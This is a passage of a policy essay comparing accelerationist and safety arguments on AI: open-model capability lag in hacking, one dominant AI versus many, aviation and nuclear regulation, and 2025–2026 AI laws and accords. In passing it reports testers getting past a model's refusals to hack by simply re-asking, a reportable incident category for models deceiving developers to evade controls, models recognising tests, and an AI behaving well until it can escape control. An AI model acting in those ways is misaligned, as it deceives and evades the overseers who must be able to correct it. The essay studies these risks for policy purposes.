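| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
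| AISI | Hacking, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag counts the best open model as having caught up with a closed one if the closed model is not clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. The true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests that their developers can't practise for, and because leading companies don't always release their best models.

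AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. The networks had no active defenders, so we can't infer from these results how often either model would succeed against a well-protected company. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

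### The same gap as a danger and a head start

Verdon wants the gap to be small so that nobody can dominate. AISI points out that the gap also gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can get the same abilities without safeguards. Mozilla benefited from this when Anthropic gave it access to Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had published the weights that day, attackers could have started looking for the same bugs when Mozilla did.

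Four to seven months is probably enough time for a company like Mozilla, which fixed more than a year's worth of bugs in one month. But hospitals and water companies can't all replace their old equipment that quickly, and governments can't prepare for an unknown disease in that time.

In August, Z.ai tried a compromise by delaying publication of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and giving selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known security flaws. A two-week delay gives some time to fix flaws, but even Mozilla needed a month for its 423 fixes.

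Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards. The safeguards were not much of an obstacle in AISI's tests anyway. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again. If a model turns out to have a dangerous ability, its developer can withdraw it only if the weights haven't been published.

### One dominant AI or many

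Mowshowitz calls the choice between one dominant AI and many competing ones "pick your poison". The owners of a single dominant AI would not have to beat a ruthless competitor and could reserve some decisions for people, but a small group would rule everyone else. With many competing AIs, nobody would be in charge, and people might hand more and more of civilisation over to AIs because their rivals had done so. He thinks people who understand tyranny best tend to choose many AIs and hope that superintelligence isn't real.

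Suppose any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity has a 10% chance of being hostile. A single dominant AI then brings a 10% risk, since nothing could stop it. With ten independent AIs, there is a 65% chance that at least one is hostile, so ten are safer than one only if the others prevent a catastrophe in more than 85% of those cases.

But a dominant AI that obeys its owners could also make them permanent rulers. If the chance of that is 20%, the total risk from one AI is 28%, and ten AIs are safer if they prevent a catastrophe more than 57% of the time. If there is also a 20% chance that ten obedient AIs would crowd people out, the success rate they need goes back up to 85%.

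Shared faults change the result. If the ten AIs are either all hostile or all safe, the chance of having any hostile AI is only 10%, the same as with one AI. Nobody would be left to stop them if they were hostile, but because the risk of hostility is the same, the choice between one AI and many depends on whether people have more to fear from dictators or from being crowded out.

Researchers could test part of this now by having one company's model monitor another's agents and checking whether it reports cheating, even when both would gain from it. If monitors from different companies rarely missed the same thing, Verdon's argument would be much stronger. The case for keeping the most capable systems in fewer hands would be stronger if evidence showed that models from different companies share the same hidden faults, or that AI helps people make pathogens faster than it helps others stop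 them. An open model that made mass killing easy would also strengthen that case, although by then it would be too late to take the model back. If a government or company used a large lead in AI to silence its opponents, that would be evidence for spreading AI more widely.

Competition among many AIs may not last. A few developers now lead the market, and open models are about half a year behind them. If AI begins to speed up its own development, that lead could give one developer the kind of dominance that Verdon wants to prevent.

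## Whether safety initiatives do better than markets

A government that tried to stop one developer from becoming that dominant, or to make every developer careful, might do it badly. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticized other economists for comparing real markets with ideal governments and then recommending intervention, which he called the "nirvana approach". Accelerationists can make the same mistake in reverse by comparing a real regulator with a market where buyers know everything and every company can pay for the harm it causes. Two older industries give us some idea of how real markets and regulators handle danger.

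### Airlines after 1978

Until 1978, a federal board decided which routes US airlines could fly and what they could charge. Congress then removed most of those controls, new airlines appeared, and fares fell. The accident rate kept falling, as it had before, although many people expected companies under pressure to skimp on maintenance. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident killed more than one person aboard a large US passenger airliner.

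This is good evidence that fierce competition and safety can coexist, but much weaker evidence that competition causes safety. Congress deregulated fares and routes, not safety, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to certify aircraft, license pilots and inspect maintenance.

In a 1990 study of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986, the economist Nancy Rose found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially if they were small. Bad management might cause both the losses and the accidents, but her result is also what we would expect if a company with thin profits has less to lose and less to spend on precautions. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found in 1988 that an airline's stock market value fell after a serious crash, but by far less than the crash cost society.

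Competing airlines also had trouble learning from one another. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an ambiguous clearance and nearly hit a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach, and all 92 people aboard died. The government then set up a confidential system so that pilots from every airline could report near misses. NASA has run it since 1976.

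### How the market and the regulator both failed at Boeing

In December 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. American Airlines, which had been buying only from Boeing, was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. Boeing gave up on designing a new aircraft and instead put larger engines on its 737, calling the new version the 737 MAX. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Airlines didn't want to pay for simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million a plane if pilots needed it. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual. Two 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

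Customers had pushed Boeing in the wrong direction, because they knew what training would cost but didn't know the software was faulty. The FAA should have caught the fault. But it had authorised Boeing employees to approve much of the design on its behalf, and congressional investigators later found that Boeing had withheld important information about the software. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the planes might have about 15 more fatal crashes over their lifetime, yet it let them keep flying. China grounded the plane within a day of the second crash and Europe soon followed, both before the United States.

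This should worry safety advocates who want AI companies to choose and pay their own inspectors. It also partly supports Beff's argument for variety, as applied to regulators. Foreign governments acted when the FAA hesitated, and nobody could have done that if the world had a single regulator.

Aviation became safe largely because investigators could study each crash and every airline could apply the lesson. That method could work for AI agents that break into companies' systems or delete files. It could also reduce the risk of extinction, if the faults that cause small accidents are the same ones that would cause extinction. But it would not help against an AI that behaved well until it could escape control.

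### What caution did to nuclear power

Nuclear power is a better example for accelerationists. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) compared American reactors finished before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 with those still under construction when it happened. The later group typically cost nearly three times as much and took more than twice as long to build. Regulators had demanded changes to half-built plants, so workers had to redo finished work. The only two reactors that American companies have both started and finished since the accident, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost more than $30 billion, about double the original estimate.

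Regulation was only one of the causes. In a 2020 study, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings, and that workers on recent projects were far less productive than the industry had expected. South Korea also regulated its reactors, but they became cheaper over several decades as builders repeated similar designs.

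Caution can also kill people by stopping them from using something safer. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to phase out nuclear power. It closed eight reactors that year and the last ones in 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal and other fossil fuels replaced much of the lost electricity, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The World Health Organization expects Chernobyl to kill up to about 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation, so on these estimates the closures killed about as many people every four years. Both figures depend on uncertain models of how pollution or radiation affects health. Germany also banned nuclear power outright, so its decision is better evidence about a permanent ban on AI than about compulsory testing.

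People should count the deaths that AI rules cause, too. Whether those deaths outweigh the benefit depends on how bad the worst accident could be. Suppose an AI rule also caused 1,100 deaths a year by delaying new medicines. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so the rule would save lives on average if it lowered the yearly risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 7 million. An accelerationist could fairly object that nobody can measure a change that small, so nobody would know whether the rule had achieved it.

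### Europe asks its first questions

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control, hacking, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test models itself and order changes. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can also restrict access to a model in Europe.

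The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could therefore be fined $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

The AI Office has powers that most safety advocates would want, but few people to use them. Its evaluation unit has a staff of 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office sent its first formal questions in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release, and separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright and their training material, topics that have little to do with extinction. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and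 appointed a scientific adviser to help with testing, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their recent incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, whether they had affected Europe and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. These are useful questions, and a customer would have had no right to an answer.

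So far, though, nobody has shown that the law has made a model safer. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, researchers and campaigners urged the EU to follow the questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also warned that the most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, but they have to obey the law whether or not they sign it. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

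### The attack California did not need to hear about

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the law covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and that its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who warn about danger.

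SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill set no particular standard for what companies disclose. A company could therefore comply by publishing and following a plan that most experts considered hopeless. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises the law for requiring only the "disclosure of intentions".

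The Hugging Face attack in July was an early test of the reporting rule. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the state office that receives the reports, told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) explains why. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident clearly did not apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. LawAI thinks the attack may have met some of these conditions, but is less sure that it met them all.

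OpenAI and outside investigators published the details anyway. But another company might have kept a similar incident secret, and then its rivals could not have learned from it. Aviation officials wanted to hear about the near miss over the mountain because nobody had died yet. California's rule leaves out many near misses like that one.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before governments write stricter rules. This makes sense when nobody knows which rules would work, and Ziosi et al. agree that California needs to ensure it learns enough about serious incidents. The law could be worth having even if it produced only that information, since publishing a plan costs a large developer very little.

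### New York, Illinois and the White House

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. From 1 January 2027, it will require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The legislature's first version would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths, with fines of up to $30 million. Hochul negotiated a version that dropped the ban and capped fines at $3 million. Since the law has not yet taken effect, any benefit so far would have to come from companies preparing for it. Illinois's SB 315 takes a similar approach to catastrophic risk, and nobody has yet shown that it has reduced the risk either. Ziosi describes both states' frameworks as inspired by California's.

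The US government chose a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. The accord covers biological and chemical threats and whether models are aligned, so it addresses some routes to catastrophe.

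But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose an auditor and a test it expects to pass. By early December, nobody had published evidence that the accord had changed any company's behavior. It could lead to something stricter, since the signers accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A federal law became somewhat more likely in November, when the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI.

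| Measure | Can a government stop a release? | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Yes, within Europe | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | No | $3 million for a repeated violation |
| White House accord | No | None |

Bengio and colleagues point out that the evidence for voluntary measures in general is also thin. They counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Regulators share one of the same problems, because European inspectors and independent auditors would have to rely on many of the tests that models can now sometimes recognise as tests.

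### When the law discourages cooperation

The companies that signed the accord also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Sharing standards is probably easy enough, but an agreement to delay their next models might break antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors to restrict output together. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the possibility of a lawsuit can discourage companies from cooperating on safety even when courts would allow it. In 2024, American regulators withdrew their general guidance on cooperation between competitors, which made it harder to know what is legal.

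Felstead wants the government to say clearly which kinds of cooperation are acceptable. Companies could then test one another's models, share reports of near misses, or agree in advance to pause if a test showed a particular danger. A free-market economist might like this safety initiative better than most, because it removes a legal obstacle and imposes no requirements. But antitrust law also protects customers from cartels, and a joint pause can save the leading companies billions. A narrow exemption for sharing test results would be much harder to abuse than one for delaying products.

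### Who is lobbying for what

Large AI companies mostly opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, although Andreessen's "bootleggers and Baptists" argument predicts that they will ask for burdensome rules to shut out smaller companies. The bill would have required audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, OpenAI, Google, Meta and a16z all opposed it, and eight members of Congress from California took the unusual step of intervening in a state bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

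SB 53 followed a year later. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened this bill too. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had privately asked European officials to soften the AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation.

The final laws also spare small companies. A start-up with Extropic's $14.1 million would be far below the $500 million revenue threshold in California and New York, and couldn't afford to train a model large enough for SB 53 to apply. These laws would therefore be a poor way for large companies to crush start-ups.

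Accelerationist investors have also been lobbying. In August 2025 a political fund called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who oppose strict state rules on AI, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Many of these donors surely believe what they say, but they also have a financial interest in the result.

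OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 fits Andreessen's prediction better. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing, and calls this a "surprising 180" because OpenAI had opposed the bill. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* is more careful, noting that OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom argued against a patchwork of state rules without naming SB 53. Either way, OpenAI was already building expensive monitoring after the Hugging Face attack, so a law that made its rivals do the same would help it compete, though it might also prevent another attack.

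Companies can also influence regulators by hiring people who understand regulation. *Trust but Verify* advises California on how to implement SB 53. One of Ziosi's co-authors on the report has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the state office that receives the incident reports, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves don't show that anyone's advice was biased. But few people understand both AI and the law, and an official who hopes to work for a developer later may hesitate to annoy it now.

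Most of this evidence suggests that regulatory capture weakens rules rather than turning them into a barrier to entry. This supports the accelerationist view that real laws will be worse than the ones safety advocates design, but not the view that markets would do better alone, because a weak disclosure law still leaves most decisions to the market. Investors who pay to weaken a law also can't fairly cite its weakness as evidence that governments are unable to reduce risk.

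Andreessen could still be right about future rules. The nuclear industry's costs rose over many years as requirements accumulated, and a licensing agency would have much more power to exclude competitors than a state office that collects reports.

### Could safety measures make the worst accident worse?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, who assume that AI does threaten humanity, argue in *AI Safety* that even a well-designed safety measure that nobody had captured might do harm. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk to improve her grip when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so giving it to her would turn a few broken bones into a death.

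Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will eventually fail, meaning that it will directly cause at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't adopt the measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that is hard to believe. They don't apply the reasoning to aeroplane maintenance checklists, because a checklist doesn't obviously make planes more dangerous over time.

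Suppose AI without safety measures would soon have an accident that killed 1 million people. The measures would prevent that accident, but people would go on to build a more powerful AI whose failure would kill 1 billion. If that failure is certain, the measures lead to 999 million more deaths. If the measures have a probability s of permanently preventing the larger disaster, the expected number of deaths is (1 − s) × 1 billion, which is below 1 million only if s is more than 99.9%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone can make AI that reliable, because fallible people have to write the rules and operate the off switches, and each further step towards perfection is harder than the last. They also think that even if safety kept up with danger on average, it would sometimes fall behind.

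This calculation assumes that the smaller accident always prevents the larger one, but a climber who falls from four feet may start again. Let r be the chance that the smaller accident teaches people to avoid the larger one. Without safety measures, the expected number of deaths is 1 million + (1 − r) × 1 billion. If r is 30%, that comes to 701 million. Safety measures with a 50% chance of success, far below 99.9%, would reduce it to 500 million.

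In this example, the measures are worthwhile whenever s is greater than r minus 0.1 percentage points. The decision therefore depends mainly on whether precautions are more likely to prevent the large disaster than a smaller disaster is to teach people how to prevent it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that people would learn slowly and imperfectly, and that the same reasoning applies to every new climb. But if people learn slowly, r is low, which strengthens the case for taking precautions the first time.

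The third premise is true of some safety work. Training with human feedback began partly as alignment research, but it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, which brought in money for more powerful models. The premise is false of limits on computing power and pauses in training, which keep AI weaker for longer. Cappelen and colleagues say their argument might support banning certain kinds of AI research and restricting hardware. An accelerationist who used their argument against safety measures would have to explain why it is wise to keep building more powerful AI.
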